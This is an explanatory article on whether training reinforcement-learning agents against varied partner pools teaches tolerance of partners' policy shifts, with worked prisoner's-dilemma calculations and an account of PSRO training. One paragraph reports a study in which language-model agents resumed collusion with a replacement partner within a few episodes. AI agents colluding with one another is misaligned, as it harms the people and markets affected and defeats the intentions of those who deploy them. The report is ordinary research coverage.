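# Training AI agents against diverse and changing partners: does it teach tolerance of policy shifts?

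## What a policy shift is and why an agent might retaliate

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, act in a shared environment, and each learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. An agent that deals repeatedly with the same partner has to cope with changes in that partner's behavior. The partner may still be learning, its developer may have replaced it with a newer version, or it may have made a mistake. One proposed remedy is to train each agent against a large and varied set of partners, which might make it tolerant of such changes but might also make it quick to punish them.

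Suppose two companies each run an agent that draws computing time from a shared cluster. In each round, an agent can keep to its share or take more, and for fifty rounds both keep to their shares. Then one company updates its agent, and in round 51 it takes more than its share. The other agent sees this move but not the update, and it must choose its move for round 52.

Cases like this are now plausible. Language-model agents already negotiate contracts, allocate computing resources and bid in markets, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the companies behind such models change the weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that customers' software calls. Users often get no explicit notice, according to earlier findings cited in *Silent Updates* (2026).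 The effect on behavior can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name hadn't changed, but in long conversations the balance between helpful and harmful behavior had flipped by the second test.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study this kind of situation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, give the payoffs from a 2005 tournament for computer programs:

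| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 for each | 0 for the agent, 5 for the partner |
| **Agent defects** | 5 for the agent, 0 for the partner | 1 for each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores more whether the partner cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). Two self-interested players who meet once therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. If they meet repeatedly, defecting now can lead the other player to stop cooperating later. The game is called mixed-motive because the players' interests partly agree (both prefer 3 each to 1 each) and partly conflict (each would like the 5). In a purely competitive game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and in a purely cooperative game, all players share one reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents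 more than 250 scenarios for testing agents in groups, and a clear majority have mixed incentives.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from what it has seen so far. It can be very short, like Au and Nau's list of situations, each with a probability of cooperating. It can also be a neural network. An episode is one complete play of a game, and it can contain many rounds. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) train networks on episodes of 100 rounds, and each network takes the history of the episode so far as its input. Researchers throughout the field use five short policies as reference points.

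| Policy | Rule | Reply to one defection after long cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | None |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | Defects, as it did before |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the co-player's last move | Defects once, then cooperates if the co-player has |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but let a defection pass with a fixed probability, say one in three | Defects two times in three, otherwise cooperates |
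| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the co-player defects once, then defect for the rest of the episode | Defects until the end |

An agent can change its behavior without changing its policy. A tit-for-tat player that starts defecting because its co-player defected is still playing tit-for-tat. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) classifies tit-for-tat as a stationary strategy because its moves depend on past actions and not on the round number.

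The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the most against it. Against both always-cooperate and always-defect, the best response is to defect every round, which earns 5 points a round against the first and 1 against the second. Against tit-for-tat, steady defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, while steady cooperation earns 3 every round and is ahead by 9 points to 7 after three rounds. The best response therefore depends on the partner, and a good policy can become a bad one when the partner is replaced or changes its own policy.

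Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe an agent whose opponent cooperates at random a quarter of the time. The agent learns to defect, which earns an average of 2 points a round, while cooperating would earn 0.75. The opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, so cooperation could now earn 3 points a round. But the agent is still defecting, so the opponent copies it, and the agent's earnings fall to 1 point a round. The agent sees its opponent stop cooperating completely, even though the new policy is friendlier.

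### Three explanations for one defection

The bad move in round 51 has at least three possible causes, and for that one round they look the same.

An unexpected move may be a slip, where the partner's policy hasn't changed but a single move came out wrong. In the 2005 tournament, each intended move was reversed with probability 0.1, and neither player could tell which moves had been reversed, even among their own. A seemingly unprovoked defection may therefore be a fair reply to a slip that the agent does not know it made. Language models have a comparable problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they put the same questions to the same version again, it disagreed with itself in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. One odd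 answer could therefore come from a change of version or from variation within the same version.

The partner's new policy may instead be harmless, or even more cooperative than the old one. For example, the update may have erased the partner's memory of the first fifty rounds, and the new version may defect once as a precaution, then cooperate with anyone who cooperates.

The partner may instead have become exploitative, in which case the new version will take its 5 points for as long as the other agent lets it.

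From here on, a policy shift means a lasting change in a co-player's policy, whether harmless or a turn to exploitation. A slip is not a policy shift. Tolerance means continuing or resuming cooperation after a co-player's behavior changes, unless the change proves to be exploitation. Always-cooperate is not tolerant by this definition because it also keeps cooperating with exploiters. A hair-trigger response is lasting retaliation or withdrawal after one unexpected action, and grim trigger is a pure example.

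Later rounds can help the agent tell the three causes apart, but only if it doesn't retaliate immediately. If the agent cooperates in round 52, a partner that slipped will probably be cooperating again, and an exploiter will defect again. If the agent defects in round 52, a tit-for-tat partner that had merely slipped will defect in round 53. The agent will then have seen two defections, which look like confirmation that the partner has turned hostile, even though the agent itself provoked the second one.

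### Two possible errors

An agent in this position can err by punishing a harmless change or by tolerating an exploitative one. With these payoffs, the first error can lose far more points. Suppose fifty rounds remain. Cooperating with an exploiter earns 0 points a round, while defecting would earn 1, so an agent that cooperates for three rounds loses 3 points. But if the defection was a slip by a tit-for-tat partner and the agent responds by defecting for good, it earns 5 points once and then 1 a round, for a total of 54. Continued cooperation would have earned 150.

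Permanent defection earns more than cooperation if the partner never retaliates. Against a player that always cooperates, it earns 250 points over the same fifty rounds. An agent that learns only from reward therefore has an incentive to "punish" a harmless, defenseless partner, and the payoffs don't penalize it for doing so.

Even mild retaliation can do lasting damage when both sides practice it. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the two then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake can restore cooperation or lead to steady mutual defection, which earns each player 1 point a round. If both players instead use generous tit-for-tat and forgive one defection in three, they return to cooperation after two retaliations on average.

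Au and Nau's tournament program learns the opponent's regular habits as rules. When a move breaks a rule, the program keeps acting on the old rule for a few rounds to see whether the change persists. If it does, the program treats the opponent as having changed, and adapts. The delay loses a few points when the opponent has really turned to exploitation, but Au and Nau judged that retaliating by mistake would be worse, because they had found cooperation hard to restore after mutual defection sets in. Their best version came third of 165 programs, and the two above it belonged to teams whose other members gave up points to help them. The method needs an opponent with regular habits, because no move stands out when play is random.

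Retaliation can also arise without any rule for it, as a by-product of learning. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. An agent that maximizes its average reward should go for the stag only if the partner does so with a probability above

(hare − stag alone) / (shared stag − stag alone),

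where each term is the payoff for that outcome. With payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone, the threshold is three quarters. A partner that is still learning tries out hares now and then, and the agent's learning rule cannot tell this from hostility. If the agent's own inclination to hunt stag drops below the threshold, every further update pushes it lower, and in the analysis of Ganguly and colleagues it never recovers. Adding caution in the obvious way makes matters worse: an agent that dislikes uncertain payoffs demands an even more reliable partner before it cooperates. They describe a dilemma between adapting so fast that experimentation looks like betrayal and being so insensitive that real signals of cooperation get lost. The second half of that differs somewhat from the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody gains by deserting a stag hunter who keeps faith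 (3 is less than 4), so there is no exploitation to absorb, and the cost of insensitivity is missed cooperation.

### A new partner or the same one altered

A partner can change between episodes or within one. In the first case, the agent meets a new partner at the start of an episode, and that partner keeps one policy until the end. In the second, the agent's current partner changes policy partway through the episode, as happens at round 51.

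Training mostly exposes an agent to partners that differ from one another, rather than to partners that change partway through an interaction. In Fictitious Co-Play, the method of *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), the partners' networks are frozen, so the learner has to do all the adapting. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), on agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates, notes that methods which sort teammates into types typically assume that a teammate's type stays the same. An agent trained this way may become very good at identifying its partner's policy in the first few rounds. But it gets no practice at noticing that the policy has changed fifty rounds later, and it may well learn to stop checking.

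Some recent work deals with the harder case. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that keeps revising its estimate of the partner's type during play, because people may change strategy several times in one episode. The line between the two cases also depends on what the agent remembers. In an experiment in *CooT* (2025), an agent plays several episodes of a cooking game with one partner, then is suddenly given another while keeping its record of the earlier episodes. To such an agent, a new partner between episodes looks much like the old partner behaving differently.

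The speed of a policy shift also matters. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish between opponents that never change, those that change a little from round to round, and those that change abruptly. A partner that is still learning often changes gradually, while an update changes its policy all at once. An agent that copes with gradual change may still fail when the change is abrupt.

### Why self-play fits an agent to one partner

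*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play has produced agents that play Go and chess beyond human level. Its weakness in cooperative tasks is that the partner always shares the agent's habits. Any convention that both copies happen to adopt earns reward, however arbitrary, and nothing in training shows the agent that others might do things differently.

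The cooperative card game Hanabi shows how arbitrary these conventions can be. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints from one another. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that separate training runs of the same learning program reached similar scores with very different conventions. For example, agents from two runs both used a hint about a card's rank to signal that a card was safe to play, but they meant cards in different positions. Agents trained together play well with each other, but their hints mislead a partner who doesn't know their convention.

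Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured how much agents lose by overfitting to their training partners in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents were separate networks that learned side by side, a close relative of self-play. They repeated each training run with only the random seed changed and then paired agents from different runs. In a game of laser tag on a small map, agents that had learned together earned a combined 30.44 points on average, while agents from different runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map the loss was 71.7%. In a game of gathering apples it was only 0.3%, presumably because overfitting to a partner does little harm when agents don't need to coordinate.

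The cause lies in what the agent experienced in training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that training improves an agent on the sequences of play that a given set of agents produces, and that an independently trained partner leads it into different sequences. An updated partner can do the same. If two copies of an agent have cooperated without a break through most of their training, a defection in round 51 puts them in a situation they have rarely encountered, and their response may depend mostly on how the network happens to generalize.

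Some learned habits can carry over to a new partner. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) contrasts language-model agents with Q-learning agents, which keep a table of how much reward each action has earned and whose collusion is fitted to a particular partner. The language-model agents had learned to accept each other's summaries as sufficient evidence. When a newcomer built on a different model replaced one of a pair of these agents and colluding was still rewarded, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

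Researchers try to counter overfitting by drawing a learner's co-players in training from a set of policies, called a population or pool. Lanctot and colleagues proposed training each new policy as a best response to a mixture of existing ones, and later researchers have filled pools with partners of different skill, habits and preferences. No single private convention works with all of them, so the learner has to pay attention to what its partner does. Agapiou and colleagues add that researchers should test agents with unfamiliar partners in any case, because agents' overfitting to one another can be mistaken for progress.

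Some evidence suggests that training with varied partners helps agents cooperate. Weis and colleagues had learning agents play half their episodes of the prisoner's dilemma against one another and half against fixed strategies with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. These agents learned to cooperate with each other, while agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. But each fixed strategy stays the same for the whole episode, and playing against these strategies teaches the agents to identify a co-player and play the best response to it. It is unclear how an agent with that skill would respond in round 51. It might wait, observe its partner further and resume cooperation, or it might classify its partner as a defector after one move and never cooperate with it again.

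## What the best response to a mixed pool does after an unexpected defection

An agent trained on a pool cannot see which partner it has drawn for an episode. It earns most by using the partner's moves to estimate how likely each kind of partner is, then choosing the reply with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities. This is called a Bayesian best response. The agent starts with each kind's share of the pool as its prior probability and updates these probabilities after every move. What the agent does in round 51 depends on which partners in the pool ever defected after a long spell of cooperation, and on what they did next.

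### How a pool becomes a set of expectations

Some programmers write this reasoning out by hand. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* reports that the dominant approach in that field is to keep a Bayesian belief over a list of partner types, often starting with equal probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a program that won a tournament in 2005. Its author, Li, guessed which strategies other people would enter. The program played tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, then switched to the best reply. Six rounds of tit-for-tat can't separate always-cooperate from other strategies that never defect first, so the program gave up the chance to exploit unconditional cooperators. It won only because Li had guessed correctly that few of them would be entered.

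A neural network can learn to behave this way without a list of types. In theory, a network with memory that trains on many tasks from one distribution comes to act as if it had a probabilistic model of those tasks (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*). Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 small tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction problems, and four were choices between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal solutions. This holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it, and either condition may fail in larger tasks.

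The slot machine argument also applies to a pool of partners with fixed policies. Unlike a slot machine, a partner reacts to the agent, but a partner with a fixed policy is still part of the environment, and its policy is the one hidden fact. The argument applies less well when the partners are also learning, because the pool then changes while the agent trains on it.

The same explanation applies to changes within an episode. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict sequences of zeros and ones whose statistics switched abruptly at unmarked points. The networks nearly matched the Bayes-optimal predictors on the kind of switching they had trained on. When all the segments had the same length, they learned the timing and predicted every switch exactly. They were not guaranteed to do well on other patterns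 of switching. Similarly, an agent whose training partners always turned hostile in round 50 might learn to expect hostility only in that round.

### A worked example

Suppose the pool contains two kinds of partner, and the agent has so far cooperated in every round. One kind plays tit-for-tat but slips with probability e in each round. The other is a turncoat, which cooperates at first but in each round has a probability h of starting to defect forever. Their shares of the pool are w1 and w2. After long cooperation the partner defects, and the probability that this was a slip is

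p = w1·e / (w1·e + w2·h).

With equal shares, e = 0.05 and h = 0.01, p is about 0.83.

The agent can forgive once, which means cooperating in the next round and defecting for good only if the partner defects again, or it can defect for good at once. To keep the comparison simple, assume for now that the partner never slips again. With a discount factor of 0.95, a point in one round counts for 95% as much as a point in the round before. One point a round forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and three points a round are worth 60.

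| | The defection was a slip | The partner has turned |
|---|---|---|
| **Forgive once** | 3 every round: 60 | 0, then 1 every round: 19 |
| **Retaliate for good** | 5, then 1 every round: 24 | 1 every round: 20 |

Compared with permanent retaliation, forgiving gains 36 points if the defection was a slip and loses 1 if it wasn't. If p is the probability that it was a slip, forgiving is better on average when 36p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/37 (about 2.7%). At p = 0.83, forgiving scores about 53 points on average and permanent retaliation about 23.

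Assuming no further slips overstates the value of forgiveness. If the partner keeps slipping at 5% and the agent gives up at the second defection, forgiving a slip is worth about 41 points instead of 60, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 18. Most of that loss comes from giving up, since an agent that forgave every slip by this partner would earn 57.

Genewein and colleagues point out that the weights in a Bayesian mixture can depend on the whole history. Here, w1 and w2 have to be the shares among partners that have behaved perfectly so far. A tit-for-tat player with a 5% slip rate has only an 8% chance of getting through fifty rounds without a slip, while a turncoat has a 61% chance of not having turned yet. So after fifty clean rounds, equal shares have become roughly 11% and 89%, and p is 0.39. After 126 clean rounds, p drops below 1/37. The longer the partner has behaved well, the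 less reason the agent has to forgive it, because slips are more common than turns in this pool. If turns were more common, a clean record would make a slip the more likely explanation. And if the partner had already defected once and then cooperated again, the agent would know that it was not a turncoat.

The table leaves out another option, which is to retaliate once and then decide whether to resume cooperating. In the round after a slip, a tit-for-tat partner copies the agent's last move and cooperates, whatever the agent does in that round, while a turncoat defects. The agent therefore learns which partner it has even if it retaliates. If the partner cooperated, the agent can resume cooperating and accept one defection in return. Against a partner that slipped, this plan earns 5, then 0, then 3 every round, for a total of 59.15. Against a turncoat it earns 20.

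Retaliating once and then making peace therefore does at least as well as permanent retaliation in both cases, and it beats immediate forgiveness when p is below 0.54. At p = 0.39, the two tolerant plans each earn about 35 points, while permanent retaliation earns about 22. In this example, permanent retaliation is never the best response if the pool contains any slips. A learner may still adopt it, because making peace means scoring zero in one round to earn more later, and the learner may not discover during training that this is worthwhile. The threshold of 1/37 matters for a learner that can only forgive immediately or retaliate permanently.

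### Three training pools

In the pool just described, partners sometimes defect by mistake and sometimes switch to defecting, and training should produce some form of tolerance. The exact rate of mistakes matters little as long as p stays well above the threshold.

If no partner ever slips, and every partner that defects after long cooperation defects forever, then the probability p is zero and the agent should retaliate at once, for 20 points against 19. The advantage is small, but no partner in training rewards forgiveness. Even if the pool contained thousands of such partners, which turned at different rates and after different openings, the best response would still be to retaliate at the first defection. The agent would never have seen a partner return to cooperation, so it would have no practice in accepting one that did. When it later met a tit-for-tat partner that slipped, it would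 lose the 36 points.

A pool may also contain no such defections. Suppose it consists of always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and none of them ever makes a mistake. Always-defect defects in the first round, and the others never defect against an agent that has always cooperated. A defection after fifty rounds of mutual cooperation therefore never occurs in training, so the agent's response to it never affects its reward. The formula for p gives zero divided by zero. The response then depends on how the agent generalizes from the histories it did encounter, as it does in self-play.

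Every unprovoked defection the network saw in training came from an always-defect player, so it might treat the defection in round 51 as a sign of one and never cooperate again. Or it might give more weight to the fifty cooperative rounds and keep cooperating. Both policies earn the same reward in training, so two runs that differ only in their random seed could produce different ones. The network does get some evidence about how to respond to defection, because some of its random moves early in training provoke partners to defect. It can learn that cooperating again restores cooperation with tit-for-tat partners, and that nothing does with grim-trigger partners. But the network defected first in all these histories, so they are an imperfect guide to a partner that defects unprovoked.

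Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, provide an equation that makes the point precise. Each of their agents has a probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperates and another of cooperating after it defects, which they call forgiveness. Cooperating costs c and gives the co-player a benefit b. Each agent repeatedly adjusts both probabilities in the direction that most raises its own payoff. Rearranged, and leaving out a positive factor, the pressure on an agent's forgiveness is

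(b·r − c) × (how often the co-player defects),

where r is how much likelier the co-player is to cooperate after a cooperative move than after a defection. If the co-player never defects, the pressure is zero and forgiveness stays wherever it happened to be. If the co-player does defect, forgiveness rises when r is above c/b and falls when it is below. So a learner needs partners that sometimes defect and that also respond to being forgiven.

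### Impatience and short games

Forgiving costs something in the next round and pays off in later ones, so it is worth less to an agent that discounts the future heavily. For a discount factor d above one half, the threshold in the worked example is

(1 − d) / (3d − 1).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a discount factor can equally be read as the probability that the game continues for another round. The same formula therefore applies to short games.

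| Discount factor | Expected rounds left | Forgiveness beats permanent retaliation when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 1/97 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1/37 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1/17 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1/7 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.50 | 2 | Never |

Large tournaments show the same tendency. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 195 strategies through more than 45,000 tournaments with the 5/3/1/0 payoffs. In one type of tournament, each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round, which the researchers drew from between 0 and 1. Strategies that mostly defect took most of the top places in these tournaments, but they no longer dominated when Glynatsi and Knight counted only those with an ending probability below 0.1.

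Developers choose an agent's discount factor and episode length, often to save computation. If the episodes are short, the agent may learn not to forgive defections, and then behave the same way with a partner it will deal with for years.

### Forgiveness in the theory of noisy games

Game theorists studied forgiveness, under the heading of noise, long before anyone trained networks on pools of partners. Repeated slips lower the scores of two tit-for-tat players even more than a single slip does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if each move has any fixed chance below one half of being played wrong, the two players earn no more over a long game than two players choosing at random. At these payoffs, that is 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would earn from steady cooperation.

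The usual remedy is generous tit-for-tat, and in 1985 Molander calculated how generous it can afford to be. Suppose a player forgives each defection with probability q. An opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − q, which costs it 3 points (0 instead of 3). The excursion breaks even at q = 1/3. An opponent that defects all the time earns 5q + (1 − q) a round, which reaches 3 only at q = 1/2. The safe rate is the smaller of the two, 1/3. (The encyclopedia's text has 25% for these payoffs, but the formula it prints yields 1/3.)

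This figure measures something different from 1/37. The Bayesian agent at p = 0.83 forgives every time because the partners in its pool have fixed policies and won't take advantage of its forgiveness. Molander's limit applies when opponents can adjust to the agent's generosity.

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which strategies that scored well spread and the rest died out. Most runs ended in universal defection. But if the starting population included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat, the exploiters wiped out their easy victims and then ran short of them. Tit-for-tat spread, and this allowed generous tit-for-tat to succeed and replace it, even though forgiveness had been a losing policy against the early population.

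Wolfe and Plotkin find a similar sequence in 2,500 selfish learners that don't imitate each other. Starting from random strategies, all of them quickly lose their forgiveness. If they all learn at the same speed, they all end up defecting. If their learning speeds differ enough, the slow learners are still rewarding cooperation when forgiveness reaches its lowest point, and the population then moves to generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate close to 1 − c/b, which is one half in their main simulations.

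The right kind of forgiveness also depends on whether the other players expect mistakes. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) reports that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective against players that haven't adapted to noise, but that a contrite version does even better against players that have. The contrite version accepts punishment for its own accidental defections without hitting back, which restores cooperation quickly without letting anyone exploit it. Wu and Axelrod also tested Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0, and found that it was not robust. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 simulations, however, strategies close to Pavlov dominated more than nine in ten of the populations that reached stable cooperation. Pavlov tries to cooperate with an unconditional defector every other round, which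 lowers its payoff when there are many defectors but not once they have gone.

*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) compared all strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can run, in a noisy game where players take turns. The cooperative populations settled on a mixture dominated by a strategy called Forgiver, which answers a defection with one defection and then tries to cooperate again. Populations where everyone always defected were also stable, as were populations where everyone played grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection. Grim trigger can therefore persist once everyone plays it, even though everyone would be better off without it.

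Some of the evidence goes against forgiveness. In Glynatsi and Knight's 5,661 noisy tournaments with error rates below one half, grim trigger had the fourth-best median rank of the 195 strategies, and always-defect also made the top fifteen. Au and Nau's patient program was designed for noise but did well only in tournaments without it. A likely reason is that there was too much noise. Glynatsi and Knight drew the error rate at random, so it averaged about one move in four in these tournaments, compared with one in ten in the tournament that Au and Nau entered. When errors are that frequent, a partner's moves depend much less on what the agent did, so forgiving the partner gains the agent little. The case for forgiveness therefore applies when errors are occasional.

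### Tolerance as an invitation to exploit

The main objection to tolerating defection is that partners may learn that it goes unpunished. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, makes the general point that the strategies that do best among themselves under noise tend to be the most forgiving, and these are also easier to exploit. For example, tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so an opponent that defects every other round never triggers retaliation. That opponent averages 4 points a round, and the tolerant player averages 1.5.

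Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of forgiveness in groups where each player has several partners and sometimes carries over its reaction to one partner into its dealings with another. In a group of tit-for-tat players, a single unconditional defector eventually ends all cooperation, however rare carry-over is. Players that forgive a third of defections contain the damage, but the defector also earns more from them. In groups of 16 where everyone deals with everyone, the forgiving players still earned more than the defector if the carry-over rate was at most 0.41. As carry-over became more common, the level of forgiveness that gave them the largest lead over the defector first rose, then fell.

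Forgiveness can have a limit, as it does in Au and Nau's program. In the worked example, the agent forgives one defection but not a second, so it loses only one point to a partner that turns to defection. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) presents a deterministic rule that corrects mistakes and still prevents repeated exploitation. A player that notices its own error plays the opposite of the opponent's last move until cooperation resumes, but returns to tit-for-tat if the opponent defects twice in a row.

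Setting the limit on forgiveness is harder than the example suggests. A tit-for-tat partner with a 5% slip rate will make its second slip after 40 rounds on average, so an agent that forgives only once will soon abandon a partner that defected only by accident. Limiting the rate of defections instead avoids this problem, but a partner that learns can defect just often enough to stay under the limit. Extortion is a more refined version of this strategy, in which a player takes the larger share while keeping cooperation the other player's best reply.

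An agent also won't learn to limit its tolerance unless training against the pool rewards it for doing so. If every partner plays tit-for-tat and occasionally defects by mistake, the best response is to always cooperate, and the agent will keep cooperating with an exploiter for the rest of the episode. To teach tolerance with a limit, the pool has to include partners that defect by mistake and return to cooperating, partners that switch to defecting permanently, and partners that defect every other round to test how much the agent will tolerate.

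## How response oracles and leagues build a training population

A developer can hand-code the partners that teach limited tolerance, but in much of the research the training process creates the pool of partners. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that adds one policy at a time and trains each to do as well as possible against a mixture of the earlier ones. League training trains many agents at the same time and uses some of them only to find weaknesses in the rest. Researchers developed both methods mainly for competitive games, and neither is sure to produce the partners an agent needs to learn tolerance.

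### Policy-space response oracles, step by step

Lanctot and colleagues introduced PSRO in 2017 as a remedy for the overfitting they had measured between separately trained agents. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with one policy for each player, usually one that moves at random.
2. Simulate games between all the current policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player makes a single choice, namely which policy to use. Solve this game for a mixture, which gives each policy a probability.
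4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning. In each training episode, draw the opponent's policy from the mixture and keep it fixed.
5. Add the new policy, simulate its missing games and return to step 3. Stop when a new policy earns no more than the existing ones do.

The "oracle" is the routine that finds the best response in step 4. Because the opponent's policy doesn't change, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will do.

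Step 3 needs a solver, a rule that turns the payoff table into a mixture. Several older methods are versions of PSRO with different solvers.

| Mixture the new policy trains against | Older method |
|---|---|
| Only the opponent's policy that is still learning | Independent reinforcement learning |
| Only the newest finished policy | Iterated best response |
| All finished policies, with equal probability | Fictitious play |
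| A Nash equilibrium of the table | Double oracle |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. With a suitable solver, PSRO is guaranteed to reach one in two-player games, according to *Fictitious Cross-Play* (2023). It can be very slow, because it trains each new policy from scratch and may have to go through every style of play before reaching the equilibrium.

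Lanctot and colleagues argued that policies trained only against equilibrium mixtures overfit to one equilibrium when the game has several, and that even in a purely competitive game they get no practice in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. As a compromise, the researchers gave every policy in the table a minimum probability of γ/(K + 1), where K + 1 is the number of policies and γ sets how much of the mixture goes to exploration. In a small version of poker, γ = 0.4 worked best for making agents hard to exploit, and γ = 0.1 worked best for exploiting weak opponents.

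### Measuring overfitting to a partner

To find out whether PSRO helped, Lanctot and colleagues used their comparison between agents from the same training run and agents from different runs, which they call joint-policy correlation. If D is the average joint score of pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

(D − O) / D.

The losses reported earlier were for agents that had learned side by side. Lanctot and colleagues then trained agents with a parallel version of PSRO, which develops a fixed number of policy levels at the same time.

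| Task | Loss, learning side by side | Loss, parallel PSRO | Score with a stranger, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 34.2% | 5.5% | 20.03 → 26.63 |
| Laser tag, largest map | 71.7% | 15.0% | 5.71 → 15.90 |
| Gathering apples | 0.3% | 0.7% | 146.89 → 139.70 − 0.96 = 138.74 |
| Finding a path | 2.2% | None | 106.32 → 91.49 |

In the apple-gathering row, PSRO agents that trained together scored 139.70, and pairing them with strangers lowered their score by 0.96 points. PSRO helped a great deal in laser tag, where agents have to react to each other. In the two tasks that need little coordination, there was almost no overfitting to remove, and the PSRO agents scored lower than agents that had learned side by side. More levels helped up to a point. On the largest laser tag map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

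The measure covers only one kind of unfamiliar partner, an agent that was trained the same way with a different seed and keeps the same policy throughout the test. An agent could have a loss of zero and still react badly when a familiar partner changes its policy in round 51.

### A run on the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what PSRO does when cooperation is possible. With the earlier discount factor of 0.95, steady cooperation is worth 60 in total and steady mutual defection 20. Suppose the table starts with always-cooperate alone. The best response is always-defect, which earns 5 points a round, or 100 in total. After PSRO adds it, the first player's payoffs are:

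| | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 60 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 100 | 20 |

Always-defect earns more in both columns, so an equilibrium solver gives it all the weight. No policy can earn more than 20 against it, so the process stops at an equilibrium of the game in which both players earn a third of what they could have earned. Starting from a random policy leads to the same equilibrium, because defecting against random moves earns an average of 3 points a round, while cooperating earns 1.5.

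PSRO could still move away from always-defect by chance. A policy that defects in the first round and then copies its co-player earns 20 against always-defect, the same as always-defect earns against itself. If PSRO happened to add this copying policy and the solver gave it enough weight, the next policy could profit by cooperating, since steady cooperation earns 57 against the copying policy. But because the two policies tie, training doesn't favor the copying policy over always-defect.

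The outcome is different if the table starts with tit-for-tat and always-defect:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 60 | 19 |
| **Always defect** | 24 | 20 |

Now there are two stable outcomes. If everyone plays tit-for-tat, switching to always-defect lowers a player's total from 60 to 24. If everyone always defects, switching to tit-for-tat lowers it from 20 to 19. Tit-for-tat does better whenever its share of the mixture is above 1/37. This is the same threshold as for forgiving once in the earlier example, because the four totals are the same.

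The solver therefore determines what the next policy learns. A solver that starts from equal shares and gradually increases the share of successful policies moves toward tit-for-tat, because at equal shares tit-for-tat averages 39.5 and always-defect averages 22. A solver that returns the other equilibrium trains the next policy to defect. The minimum probability that Lanctot and colleagues add can prevent this. With γ = 0.4 and two policies, tit-for-tat keeps at least a fifth of the mixture, which is enough for cooperating to score higher than defecting.

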